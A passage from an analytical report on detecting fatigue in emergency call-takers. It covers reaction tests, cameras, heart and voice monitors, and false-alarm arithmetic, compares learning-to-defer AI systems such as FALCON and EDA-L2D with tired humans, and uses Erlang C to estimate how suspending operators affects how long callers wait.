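A three-minute test every two hours would also take up 2.5% of each call-taker's shift, which for ten call-takers adds up to a quarter of one person's time. A call-taker can't take the test during a call and might need somewhere quiet. *The Association between Working Hours with Vigilance and Executive Function* tested intensive-care nurses in a quiet room about 50 metres from the ward. New users also do badly at first. PHI Health's staff failed 10.6% of their first two tests, and the analysis left those tests out. A service that acted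 on results from the first day would therefore suspend people for being unfamiliar with the tablet.

The miners' smartwatch test takes a minute or less, but its results are harder to use because individual reaction times varied much more than the average did over the day. The average was 573 milliseconds between 2 and 5 a.m. and about 546 during most of the rest of the day, while individual reactions had a standard deviation of about 140 milliseconds. If the times followed a bell curve, a random reaction from between 2 and 5 a.m. would be slower than a random one from those other hours only about 55% of the time. Averaging many taps would help, but it wouldn't remove lasting differences between people.

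Talebi and colleagues also discarded about a third of the reactions as implausibly fast or slow, including any over 1.25 seconds. They thought the slow ones were probably lapses, which a fatigue test should count. When they compared drivers with their own results from just before the shift, the median slowdown was 5.9% by day and 2.9% by night, although a fatigue detector should show more slowing at night. They suggested a threshold of 590 milliseconds, but it came from a single driver, and they warned against applying it to everyone.

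### Cameras and heart monitors

*Graph-Based Recognition of Simulated Train-Driver States From Facial and Upper-Body Keypoints* (2026) sorts drowsiness detectors into three kinds, which monitor the vehicle, the driver's body signals, or the driver's face and posture through a camera. The last two could also work for a call-taker at a desk.

Cameras usually look for drooping or closed eyelids. One common score, PERCLOS, is the percentage of eyelid closure over a period. On the scale that Favaro and colleagues describe, a "very drowsy" person may close their eyes for two seconds or longer, and an "extremely drowsy" person for more than four. A call-taker in either state should stop taking calls. Eyelid measures could still miss a call-taker who is awake and looking at the screen but choosing the wrong answers.

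Sensors that seem promising in a laboratory may also fail at work. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) tested several at once on 14 professional drivers in a train simulator and on six others on a real track closed to other trains. Each driver drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a demanding memory task and then drove again. The drivers rated themselves sleepier afterwards, but their blinks didn't get longer, their brain activity didn't change as predicted, and they spotted targets beside the track faster than before, perhaps because they now knew what to look for.

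Only heart-rate variability (how much the time between heartbeats varies) and breathing rate changed as predicted in both settings, but none of the before-and-after differences was statistically significant. On the real track, where vibration broke sensor connections, only three of the six drivers produced usable blink data.

The blink result may depend on the source of fatigue. Bosch and colleagues cite an earlier road study in which blinks did indicate impaired driving after severe sleep loss. A camera might therefore detect fatigue in a call-taker who has been awake all day but miss it in one who slept well and has just handled an hour of cardiac arrests.

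An alarm based on heart rate or blood pressure would have to distinguish a tired operator from one who has just had a terrible call, because upsetting calls can also affect the heart. *Cortisol levels and perceived stress in emergency call operators* reports measurements taken from 23 dispatchers and call operators in Poland every two hours during a 12-hour day shift. The operators became less aroused as the day went on, but their blood pressure early in the shift also rose with stress, and their heart rate late in the shift varied with the time they spent on calls.

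Missouri S&T's *Fighting fire dispatcher burnout* (2024) describes a project that measured fire dispatchers with smartwatches, other sensors and balance tests after their shifts. The team was still sorting the data at the time. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* that projects to monitor air traffic controllers, who do a similar kind of desk job, had reached testing but not routine use. The researchers suggest trying monitoring first in computer games, then in increasingly realistic simulators, and only then on the job.

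### Voice and changes in call handling

Voice seems a natural choice for a service that already records its calls. In *Meta-Learning Approaches for Speaker-Dependent Voice Fatigue Models*, Polle, Norbury and colleagues (2025) used 10,286 recordings that 1,185 shift workers made before and after work over two weeks. The workers read set texts aloud, and software turned the first 20 seconds of each recording into a list of numbers describing the voice. A model then compared each recording with earlier ones from the same person and estimated whether the speaker had been awake for at least ten hours.

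With six or seven earlier recordings, the best model had an AUC of 0.78, meaning that it would correctly rank a recording from a "fatigued" speaker against one from a rested speaker 78% of the time. It was less accurate for women and for speakers of US English. That is a problem for American dispatch, where 76% of respondents to APCO International's survey were women.

Another limitation is that the model predicts time since sleep, not performance. A service could find out time since sleep by asking, and the work rota already reveals much of it. When recordings alternated between the start and end of shifts, a version of the model with no speech data reached an AUC of 0.92 from the pattern alone. The researchers shuffled the recordings to remove this shortcut. They did not use real calls, in which a frightened caller might change the operator's voice more than tiredness does. Salley has built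 a proof of concept for dispatch, but it detects stress rather than fatigue and uses dispatcher-like speech, not real calls.

Changes in call handling are closer to what a service cares about, so a centre could look for longer pauses, skipped questions or more corrected answers. The nearest evidence that this might work comes from doctors' notes. Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, used notes from 129,228 emergency visits to train a model to recognise doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days. The model also flagged notes written on overnight shifts or after doctors had seen many patients. For each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue, the share of doctors' heart-attack tests that found a problem was 18% lower. A later version appeared in a journal as *A machine learning model using clinical notes to identify physician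 fatigue* (2025).

This is stronger evidence than a link with hours of sleep, because it concerns the quality of decisions. But a pattern across thousands of visits doesn't mean the model can identify one tired doctor on one night. A dispatch version would also have to account for changes in the mix of callers. A different method infers an operator's reliability from whether their past decisions proved right, but it depends on the service learning the right answers soon enough.

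### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if operators are rarely impaired. Suppose that operators are impaired in 5% of the hours they work, and that a detector raises an alarm in 80% of impaired hours (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the other hours (its specificity). Over 1,000 hours, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

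In 1,000 operator-hours, 50 are impaired, and the detector catches 40 of them. The other 950 are sound, but it raises an alarm in 95 of those. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. In general, if p is the share of hours that are impaired, the chance that an alarm is correct is:

(p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

The detector would raise about 16 alarms over the 120 operator-hours of a night shift at the hypothetical centre, and 11 of them would be false.

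A second test makes suspensions much more accurate. Suppose the centre gives everyone who triggers an alarm another test with the same accuracy, and suspends only those who fail both. Then 32 of the 40 correct alarms and 9.5 of the 95 false ones lead to suspension, so 77% of suspensions are correct. However, the centre misses 18 of the 50 impaired hours instead of 10.

| Share of operator-hours impaired | Alarms correct after one test | Alarms correct after two tests |
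|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 39% |
| 5% | 30% | 77% |
| 20% | 67% | 94% |

The bottom row shows why the time of day is useful even though it can't show whether a particular operator is tired. If impairment is much more common at 4 a.m., the same alarm is much more likely to be correct then.

The two-test figures assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Someone with naturally slow reactions might fail a tablet test and then a smartwatch test while alert. If half of the operators wrongly flagged by the first test also failed the second, only 40% of suspensions would be correct. A camera followed by a reaction test would probably be better than two reaction tests.

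Nobody knows how often dispatchers are impaired (p), and the figure depends on what counts as impaired. APCO International's survey doesn't provide it because the survey screened for general fatigue, not fitness in a particular hour. PHI Health's staff failed 2.1% of their reaction tests.

Published accuracy can also mislead, because researchers often test detectors on groups in which fatigue is common. In the voice study, 45% of recordings counted as fatigued, and 67% of the best model's alarms were correct. Its results imply a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of about 72%. At those rates, if 5% of operators were fatigued, only 11% of its alarms would be correct.

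### Choosing a response to an alarm

Whether a 30% chance of impairment is enough to suspend a call-taker depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false suspension removes a fit call-taker and gives the others more work, while a missed impairment leaves callers with someone who may misjudge them. With one test, the centre makes 95 false suspensions to catch 40 impaired hours, so suspension is worthwhile only if missing an impaired hour does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false suspension.

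That condition is fairly easy to meet when lives are at stake, but if a second test is available, the relevant comparison is between one test and two. Relying on one test instead of two catches eight more impaired hours and adds about 86 false suspensions. Skipping the second test therefore makes sense only if missing an impaired hour is nearly 11 times as harmful as a false suspension.

The harm from failing to detect an hour when an operator is too tired is very uncertain. In the English data on telephone triage, fatigue could account for at most about one extra case of potential under-triage per hundred night calls. If this extra risk is spread evenly across clinicians, a detector can't help much, since the colleague who takes over is just as tired. If it all comes from the worst 5% of operator-hours, those hours add up to about 20 cases per hundred calls, and replacing the clinicians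 during them would be well worth several false alarms. No study has measured how the risk is distributed.

A service can avoid much of this problem by responding more mildly to weaker evidence. A prompt does almost no harm if the alarm is false, so one alarm is enough to justify sending one. The text-message trial suggests that prompts make people feel more alert, at least for a while.

A second check takes more staff time because a colleague has to do it. The centre could save time by checking only decisions to close a case without sending help, which makes sense if its tired operators tend to under-triage.

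A break removes the operator for longer, but it's much easier to accept than a suspension, and the operator may have been due one anyway. Favaro and colleagues recommend that a Waymo driver who takes a break after a high sleepiness rating should rate themselves again afterwards. If the rating hasn't improved, a supervisor can step in. PHI Health was considering at least an hour of protected rest after a failed reaction test. It expected this to affect about 2% of duty shifts, which it thought was manageable.

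Suspension then follows repeated or confirmed signs of fatigue. When a camera raises an alarm in Waymo's framework, the system alerts the driver at once, for example with a sound and a vibrating seat. To confirm the alarm, several people independently rate the driver's drowsiness from the video. They can't tell whether a clip comes from an alarm or from routine monitoring, so the alarm can't influence their ratings. But they all judge the same video, so someone who simply looks sleepy could fool them all. A supervisor then contacts the driver and may suggest a break or, in serious cases, have someone collect both driver and car. Waymo suspends a driver's right to operate the cars only as a last resort, when fatigue keeps recurring after other help has failed.

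A dispatch centre would need to adapt this for use during calls, because a flashing light while a call-taker is giving CPR instructions could do more harm than the fatigue. Unless the call-taker has fallen asleep, it would usually be better to alert the supervisor silently and run the second test after the call.

### Why a punitive trigger could fail

Operators who expect to lose pay, shifts or their good reputation after a fatigue alarm have a reason to prevent one. Self-report is the easiest measure to manipulate, because a tired person can give a lower fatigue rating. Reaction tests are harder to fake, but an operator could drink coffee just beforehand or avoid the test. If the system compares operators with their own normal speed, they could also respond slowly while it measures that speed.

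Workers may hide fatigue even from colleagues. People who worked in pairs in Waymo's test cars told the company in listening sessions that they took pride in not looking tired in front of each other. They were reluctant to report a colleague they felt close to, and tended to time their breaks around the other person's needs. Each assumed the other would speak up if something was wrong. Favaro and colleagues concluded that a second person in the car wasn't enough protection by itself. A dispatch room that relies on workers to report tired colleagues could have the same problem.

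Ambulance staff have little or no incentive to admit to fatigue on the job, according to Patterson and colleagues. Talebi and colleagues list resistance from employees and unions among the main obstacles to fatigue monitoring, and Grzeszczuk and colleagues warn that operators may fear that employers will use monitoring to get rid of them. Workers are therefore likely to hide fatigue, but these findings don't show how common this is or how much punishment increases it. Measuring the effect of punishment would require comparing similar workplaces with and without penalties.

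PHI Health's figures come from a period when the company took no action on failed tests and staff who felt unfit could remove themselves from duty without risking their jobs. The company planned to start acting on failures in the next phase. If the failure rate then falls, staff may be sleeping more, or they may have found ways to pass while tired. To tell which, a service would also need to review a random sample of calls for mistakes.

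Waymo's framework keeps self-ratings out of formal drowsiness scores and performance reviews to protect honest reporting. This seems sensible, but drivers who know they could eventually lose their driving role over repeated fatigue still have some reason to hide it. A dispatch centre could reduce that incentive by paying people in full while they rest and keeping alarms out of their disciplinary records, within legal limits on monitoring. It would still need a way to deal with people who are regularly too tired to work, and they have the most to lose by admitting it.

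## When does an AI decision beat a tired human's?

An AI system should take over a tired operator's decision if it would probably do less harm on that call. Fatigue lowers the standard the AI has to meet, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose a call-taker gets 96% of some kind of decision right when rested and 94% when tired. An AI that gets 90% right is worse than the tired call-taker, while one that gets 98% right is better than even the rested call-taker, so the centre could use it whether or not the call-taker is tired. Fatigue affects who should decide only if the AI's accuracy is between 94% and 96%.

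FALCON and EDA-L2D (expert-drift-adapted learning to defer), a system built by Mou and colleagues, repeat this comparison as a person tires. Both did better than systems that ignore fatigue, but mostly in tests with simulated people, whose performance declined much more than triage nurses' performance seems to during a day shift.

### The basic rule

Learning to defer compares the AI with the human on each case. Write a(x) for the AI's chance of being right on a case x, and h(x) for the human's. If the AI decides, the chance of an error is 1 − a(x). If the human decides, it is 1 − h(x). The human is therefore at least as good a choice whenever:

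h(x) ≥ a(x)

The AI's and the tired human's chances of being right should be judged for the case at hand, because averages can mislead. An AI that is right on 90% of all calls might be right on only 60% of calls from frightened children. A tired call-taker who is right on 75% of those calls should still take them.

Mou and colleagues let the human's chance vary with time, so the rule becomes h(x, t) ≥ a(x). The AI's chance doesn't depend on t because they assume that an image is no harder to classify at the end of a session than at the beginning. This is reasonable for images, but the mix of callers in a dispatch room changes overnight, so an AI trained mainly on daytime calls might also get worse at 4 a.m.

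Mou and colleagues also point out that tracking fatigue helps only if the human is better than the AI on some kind of case during one part of the session and worse on it during another. Otherwise, each kind of case should go to the same decision-maker throughout.

### Weighing errors by harm

The basic rule counts a missed cardiac arrest and an unneeded ambulance as one error each. To weigh them by harm, let w be the number of unneeded ambulances that would be as bad as one missed emergency. The expected harm from each decision-maker is then:

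w × (chance of missing an emergency) + (chance of sending an unneeded ambulance)

The call should go to whichever of them has the lower figure. This can reverse the result, as in these invented figures for 1,000 calls:

| | Missed emergencies | Unneeded ambulances | Total errors | Harm if w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired call-taker | 4 | 196 | 200 | 596 |
| AI system | 8 | 92 | 100 | 892 |

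The AI makes half as many errors as the tired human. It sends 104 fewer unneeded ambulances but misses four more emergencies, so it does more harm than the human if a missed emergency is more than 26 times as bad as an unneeded ambulance (104 / 4 = 26).

This comparison may be unfair to the AI, which should also take harm into account when it chooses an answer. If the chance of an emergency is p, and missing one does w times as much harm as sending an unnecessary ambulance, then sending nobody has an expected harm of w × p and sending an ambulance has an expected harm of 1 − p. Sending one is better when p is above 1 / (1 + w). With w at 100, the AI should send an ambulance whenever the chance of an emergency is more than about 1%. An AI tuned this way would miss fewer emergencies and send many more ambulances, and it might then beat the tired call-taker. A centre should tune the AI this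 way before comparing it with its staff.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) weights each training error by the harm of getting that case wrong. Someone still has to choose the weights. Dispatch services seem to put a high value on avoiding misses. According to *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, Oslo's emergency centre gave high priority to 85% of severely injured patients, but also to 89% of patients with less serious injuries. All 3,633 patients were in a trauma registry, so these rates don't describe ordinary calls. The right weights also change during the night, because an unneeded ambulance does more harm when no others are free.

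Fatigue makes the weights more important because it may change which errors people make. If the Scottish nurses' extra referrals before a break were unnecessary, the nurses became less accurate without becoming more dangerous. A system that counted all errors equally might suspend them when they were least likely to miss an emergency.

FALCON and EDA-L2D count only errors. In FALCON's simulations, people who make a mistake pick a wrong answer at random, but a tired operator may well err more often in one direction.

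### How FALCON keeps track of fatigue

Zhang and colleagues describe a person's accuracy after n decisions with a curve in two parts:

- Warm-up: start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)²
- Decline: floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k × (n − n_mid)))

Here n_peak is the number of decisions at which the warm-up ends, n_mid is the number at which accuracy is halfway between its peak and its floor, and k sets how steep the fall is. In their first example, a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% on the fifth decision and then falls towards 70%, with n_mid at 37.5 and k at 0.1.

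| Human decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 95.6% |
| 30 | 90.4% |
| 40 | 83.1% |
| 44 | 80.3% |
| 45 | 79.6% |
| 60 | 72.9% |
| 100 | 70.1% |

If the AI is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, the human is the better choice for 44 of the session's 100 decisions and the AI for the other 56. Splitting them this way gets about 85 right, compared with 81 if the human decides them all and 80 if the AI does.

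FALCON places the person on the curve by counting the decisions they have made. The count doesn't change when the AI decides, so giving cases to the AI slows the person's fatigue. Every case the person decides adds the same amount, so a cardiac arrest would count no more than a misdialed call.

This count may be the wrong measure for telephone triage, because the Scottish nurses' decisions changed with the number of calls since their last break, not with the total number of calls. A version for triage would probably have to reset the count at each break.

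The rest of FALCON is a constrained Markov decision process, a standard way to plan a series of choices when each one affects what comes next. FALCON scores a point whenever the decision-maker it chose gets a case right. It learns by trial and error to score as many points as it can over a whole session, practicing on many simulated sessions, each with a different fatigue curve.

The constraint limits the human's workload to a range. For example, the researchers set a minimum of 55% of cases and a maximum of 65%, which leaves the AI about 40%, a share called coverage. If the system sends the human too many cases during training, a penalty grows until the system stops doing so. Another penalty discourages it from sending too few.

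These limits apply to the average over many sessions, so a single session can exceed them. A dispatch centre would want a firm limit per person per night. A minimum can also defeat the purpose of tracking fatigue. In the example above, a minimum of 55 human decisions would make the person continue for 11 cases after falling behind the AI.

### Why the best policy may save the human for later

Choosing the better decision-maker for each case separately can give a worse result over a whole session, because every easy case the human takes leaves them more tired for the hard ones.

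Suppose a session has 50 easy cases followed by 50 hard ones. The AI is right on 90% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. The human's accuracy follows the curve above for both kinds of case. The case-by-case rule gives the human the first 30 easy cases, because the human is slightly more accurate than the AI on those. The AI takes the next 20, and the human, already tired, takes all 50 hard ones. About 85 of the 100 decisions are right.

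If the AI takes all the easy cases instead, the human starts the hard ones fresh, and about 90 decisions are right. Under the case-by-case rule, the human also helps with the easy cases, which adds between one and two correct answers there but loses about seven on the hard cases.

A better rule is to send a case to the human only if the human's advantage on it is at least as large as the expected loss on later cases from the extra fatigue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for experts who never tire but have a queue. Its system passes a case to an expert only if the expected loss from the AI's error is greater than the combined loss from using the expert's time and delaying later cases.

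Saving the human for later cases works only if the service can roughly predict what those cases will be. FALCON trained on cases in random order, so it could learn the usual mix and save the human for cases the AI handled poorly. A centre can work out how many serious calls it gets on an average night, but not whether tonight's will come at 2 a.m. or 6 a.m. The benefit in the example is also somewhat exaggerated because real people, unlike FALCON's simulated ones, do worse on hard cases.

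### FALCON's results

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images: everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone, and photographs that people had labelled by emotion. They averaged the combined accuracy of the human and AI over every level of coverage, from the human deciding everything to the AI deciding everything. FALCON beat the best competing system by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points.

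The advantage depended heavily on how tired the simulated people became. For everyday objects, the advantage was 0.8 points when the person's accuracy stayed above 80% and 5.0 points when accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 decisions. Both figures are for systems trained and tested on the same pattern of fatigue. When accuracy barely changed, sharing the work between the person and the AI did no better than leaving it all to one of them. Telephone triage is probably much closer to that situation, at least by day.

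In the paper's section on "real-world human studies", the researchers tested FALCON with simulated rather than real people, who classified colon tissue. The simulated people's performance declined along a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again beat its competitors, which shows that it can handle a decline as large as one measured in real professionals.

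### How EDA-L2D uses recent outcomes

EDA-L2D uses a recurrent neural network, a program that carries a running summary from one case to the next, to decide whether the person or the AI should take each case. It doesn't need a formula for fatigue. The network bases each decision on the new image and whether the person's last checked answer was right. When the AI takes a case, the network reuses the last known result.

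The researchers also tried a simpler version with no memory. It learns a separate rule for each position in the session, like a timetable of when the person tends to be reliable.

The main test of EDA-L2D used small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks. Simulated people followed the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers, who had each labelled 200 images. For one worker's curve, the human and AI together were 93.7% accurate with EDA-L2D, compared with 90.4% with a system that ignored time. The gains for the other two curves were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points.

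Recent outcomes added little accuracy. The timetable version reached 93.8% for the first worker's curve, and the network reached 93.3% without receiving any outcomes. It had trained on that curve, so it had already learned when the worker got worse. Outcomes helped more when the simulated worker had an unexpected lapse, but even with a 15-point drop, they added less than 0.6 points of accuracy.

The three workers were also unusual. Only 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled the images got worse by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their session, and the researchers picked the three from those 18. The worker with the largest gain was nearly perfect for about 120 images, then became much less accurate, and also failed four of ten attention checks. This looks more like someone who stopped trying than a tired professional.

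Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the workers' real ones, in their original order. EDA-L2D improved accuracy by 3.8 points for the first worker (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0), 1.8 for the second (0.5 to 3.3) and 0.8 for the third (−0.3 to 1.9). This is the best evidence from either paper that the approach can work with real people's mistakes, which depend on the image as well as the time. But the curves used in training came from these same answers, so the replay doesn't test how well the system would do with someone new.

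On chest X-rays, EDA-L2D raised the average AUROC (the same measure as the AUC used for voice detectors) from 0.792 to 0.836. The simulated radiologist's accuracy followed the ups and downs of real trainees' reports over a working week. At a realistic size, these changes were too small to affect who should decide, which may be the most useful finding for dispatch. The researchers therefore doubled the differences between days and multiplied the swings within each day by six. They describe the result as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

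In a further test that resembles overtime, the researchers extended the sessions from 50 cases to 60 and made the simulated worker ten points less accurate in the extra cases. For one of the three curves, EDA-L2D then did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time, while the timetable version stayed slightly ahead of that system.

### Why outcomes come too late in dispatch

Researchers can check an answer about an image immediately because they already have the correct label, but the true outcome of an emergency call usually becomes known only after the shift, if at all. Aléx, Gardfall and colleagues (2025), in *Having oneself as a stake*, interviewed 16 Swedish emergency call operators, some of whom never learned what happened after the caller hung up. Ambulance staff meet the patient, but a quarter of those in a German survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome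 feedback*, never heard about patients' treatment after taking them to hospital.

Services can instead look at what the patient did next, as Sexton and colleagues did over 24 hours. Using a 72-hour window, *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* reported under-triage of 4.9%. These measures are useful for reviewing a service, but they come too late to guide a decision during a night shift. On a 12-hour shift, even the first call's 24-hour result arrives 12 hours after the shift ends.

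A crew's assessment of the patient comes much sooner. *Utilisation of a GP-staffed emergency response unit* compared Norwegian dispatchers' ratings with a nurse's assessment at the scene. Of the patients dispatchers had rated "urgent", one step below "acute", the nurse placed 3.5% in the most serious group, red, and 15.1% in the next, orange.

However, a crew can assess only the patients it visits. A system that learned from these assessments would soon detect operators who sent too much help, but it might get no result when an operator wrongly sent nobody. It would then suspend operators who over-triage and keep those who under-triage on duty, even though under-triage is more dangerous.

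Even with instant and perfect feedback, a centre would see too few errors in one night to tell reliably whether a call-taker is tired. Suppose a call-taker handles 50 calls a night and gets 4% of them wrong when rested and 8% when tired. That is an average of two errors on a rested night and four on a tired one. If the centre suspended anyone who reached four errors, it would suspend a rested call-taker on about 14% of nights and miss a tired one on about 43%. Most of the shift might also be over by the fourth error.

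Some systems try to learn faster by experimenting. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for experts who come and go and whose accuracy changes, perhaps because they are tired. The system learns only whether the chosen decision-maker was right, so it occasionally picks an action at random to gather data on the others. That action can be any possible answer or any available expert. In dispatch, this could mean giving a caller a random priority, which no service could accept. It would be safer to have a second person judge a random sample of calls without changing what happens to the caller.

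The AI's own errors are hard to see too. In the system Saketos and colleagues designed, nobody checks an answer unless it goes to an expert. They therefore use the low end of the plausible range for the AI's accuracy until enough checked answers justify a higher figure, so more cases go to people at first. This seems sensible for emergency calls. But their method assumes the experts are always right, so a service with tired experts would need some other way to check the answers.

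### How a dispatch call differs from an image

FALCON and EDA-L2D make one choice per image, whereas a dispatch decision can involve several linked judgements. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), based on observation of a specialist dispatch hub, identifies three key steps in dispatch work and describes calls moving between them in complex ways. An AI could be better than a tired dispatcher at one step and worse at another, so a centre would need to compare them at each step.

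Choosing either the human or the AI can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the right answer depends on two facts. The AI can use only one, such as a reading of vital signs, and a human has to supply the other, such as what the patient says about their medical history. If each fact is equally likely to be true or false, a decision based on only one fact is right at most half the time, so choosing between the human's decision and the AI's doesn't help. Combining the two facts gives the right answer every time. In dispatch, a tired call-taker may still notice how a caller is breathing, which an AI working from a transcript would miss. For calls like this, adding the AI as a second opinion may be better than suspending the call-taker.

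The mix of cases an AI passes on can also make the human less accurate. FALCON and EDA-L2D assume that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on this mix. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Too Much of the Same* with 226 online participants, who each classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when these made up half the images, but only 62% when they made up 90%. The researchers think people expected a more even mix, so after giving the same answer many times in a row they began to doubt it and switched.

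This could matter in dispatch because an AI tends to hand over particular kinds of case. Pesenti and colleagues set three systems to hand over about 10% of all chest X-rays, and the systems handed over between 38% and 48% of the images in the rarer class. A call-taker who receives one serious case after another might start to doubt that the next is serious. The participants weren't trained operators and got no feedback, so the effect may be smaller in practice. But a ten-point drop in accuracy is larger than most estimates of fatigue's effect on telephone triage, and a system that monitored only accuracy could easily misclassify it as fatigue.

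### A comparison that a centre could make now

A centre could use past calls, rather than live feedback, to find out whether an AI would do better than its staff at night. It could link the calls to hospital records, run the AI on the recordings, and compare its harm-weighted errors with the staff's for each type of decision and hour of the day. Suppose the AI did less harm than the staff at 4 a.m. but not at noon when deciding whether to close a call without sending an ambulance. The centre would then have grounds to let the AI make only that decision when an operator shows signs of fatigue overnight.

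This is essentially the timetable version of EDA-L2D, which did about as well as the version that followed recent outcomes. It wouldn't show whether a particular operator was unusually tired, so the centre would still need a separate fatigue alarm. It would also test the AI on conversations that a human had led. If a tired call-taker forgot to ask about chest pain, the recording wouldn't contain the answer, and the AI might make the same mistake. To find out whether the AI would have asked, the centre would have to let it question callers itself, probably with actors first.

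## Can backup humans absorb the work?

Human backups can absorb the work of one suspended operator if the service has staff to spare at that hour, and many services don't. In the hypothetical 911 centre, removing one of the ten call-takers during a busy spell would roughly triple the average wait for an answer, but callers would hardly notice on a quiet night. The centre could also turn to a supervisor, someone at home, another centre or a clinician, but each has drawbacks.

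### Colleagues on the floor

A colleague in the same room is the easiest backup to arrange, because they already have a login and know the area. But NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) requires an appropriately trained person to carry out triage, to the standard set by the triage software's licence. A dispatcher who has never qualified on the software therefore can't pick up a 999 call when the room is short-staffed.

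At SECAmb, when a patient's life may be in danger, the nearest available senior call-taker or clinician already gives the call-taker "side-by-side" support. The clinician should ideally have NHS Pathways training, but as a last resort any registered clinician in the room can help, alongside a senior call-taker or team leader. This would suit a call-taker who triggers a fatigue alarm mid-call, because the caller wouldn't have to start again with someone new, but it takes two people to handle one caller.

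If the centre takes the call-taker off the phones completely, the other nine have to answer everything. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for planning call centres, estimates how long callers then wait. It needs the number of call-takers, c, and the load, a, which is the number of calls per minute multiplied by the average length of a call in minutes. Four calls a minute lasting two minutes each give a load of 8, enough to keep eight people busy on average. The formula first works out the chance that a caller has to wait at all:

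- q = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a)
- s = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1) / (c−1)!
- chance of waiting = q / (s + q)

The average wait, counting callers who get an immediate answer as zero, is then:

chance of waiting × average call length / (c − a)

With ten call-takers, the chance of waiting is 0.409, so the average wait is 0.409 × 120 / 2, or about 25 seconds. With nine, it is 0.653 × 120 / 1, or about 78 seconds.

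| Call-takers | Share of time on calls | Average wait | Callers waiting over two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 67% | 4 seconds | 0.3% |
| 11 | 73% | 10 seconds | 1% |
| 10 | 80% | 25 seconds | 6% |
| 9 | 89% | 78 seconds | 24% |
| 8 | 100% | keeps growing | keeps growing |

The wait triples because losing one of its ten call-takers halves the centre's spare capacity. The workload already took up the equivalent of eight call-takers' time, so the capacity left for sudden rushes falls from two call-takers to one.

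NHS England expects ambulance services to answer 999 calls in 10 seconds on average. At this load, the centre would need 11 call-takers on duty to meet that standard, and 12 to be able to suspend one.

The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady average rate, that call lengths vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that all call-takers work equally fast. It also assumes that callers are answered in order and never hang up. Some real callers hang up, which shortens the queue, though they may ring again. The 78 seconds is a long-run average, and waits would take something like an hour to build up to it, so a 15-minute break would lengthen waits much less than a suspension for the rest of the night.

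A load of 8 is probably high for 4 a.m. At a load of 5, going from ten call-takers to nine would raise the average wait only from about 1 second to 2. The centre could suspend two of the ten and still keep the average under 7 seconds. A centre could therefore work out in advance how many people it can spare at each hour of the night.

### How one suspension can lead to another

Each of the ten call-takers has about 12 minutes an hour between calls. When nine share the work, each has less than seven. Proper breaks would become rarer, but the Scottish and Swedish studies conflict on whether that changes decisions, so the nine might cope well for an hour or two. Any estimate of how much a dispatcher's suspension tires their colleagues is still a guess.

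But if each of the nine took just five seconds longer per call, the load would rise to 8.3 and the average wait would eventually reach about 143 seconds. If one of them then triggered an alarm and the centre suspended that person too, the remaining eight would face a load of more than eight, and the queue would keep growing until fewer people rang or a call-taker came back.

False alarms make this more likely. The hypothetical fatigue detector described earlier would raise about 16 alarms in a 12-hour shift, most of them false. If each alarm led to an hour's suspension, an average of 1.3 call-takers would be off the phones at any time. Two or more would be off about 40% of the time, assuming the alarms were unrelated. Requiring a second test would cut that 40% to about 6%. In practice, alarms would probably cluster in the early morning, when everyone is tired, so a second test might help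 less then.

The simplest protection is to limit how many people the centre can suspend at once. After the centre reaches that limit, the next person to trigger an alarm could keep answering calls but would need a second opinion before closing a call without sending help.

The centre could also reduce the load by shortening calls. With nine call-takers, about five callers would be waiting on average, which meets one of SECAmb's two conditions for Emergency Rule, under which call-takers cut triage short. If this took 20 seconds off the average call, the average wait would fall from 78 seconds to about 13. But call-takers would know less about some patients, and someone might have to ring those patients back.

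American centres may have calls that can safely wait. In a 2024 survey described in Route Fifty's *911 call centers cope with more calls, fewer workers*, respondents said administrative calls made up 60% to 75% of their volume. A centre could let those calls queue when short-staffed, as long as it could separate them from emergencies early enough.

### Supervisors and staff at home

A supervisor usually has the access and training to take over straight away, but would have to stop supervising. SECAmb's team leaders, for example, need to watch the queue for Emergency Rule when call-takers are scarcest. A supervisor can therefore reasonably take over one difficult call, but is a poor choice to cover the next three hours.

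An on-call operator at home might be better rested. But they would have to wake up and travel in or log on remotely, and people can be groggy for a while after waking. NHS England requires ambulance services to have tactical advisers on call to advise commanders and other staff on unusual incidents. A service with enough call-takers could set up a similar rota for them.

The emergency communications centre in Hartford, Vermont, doesn't always have a second person on shift to take over. VTDigger's *'Where is your emergency?'* (2026) reports that the centre had six specialists and four vacancies in November 2026. It tries to avoid one-person shifts but sometimes has no choice, so it keeps two radios and a phone on top of the toilet tank. One specialist, Christina Kramer, often works 65 to 70 hours a week and once took a call about a traffic accident from the bathroom.

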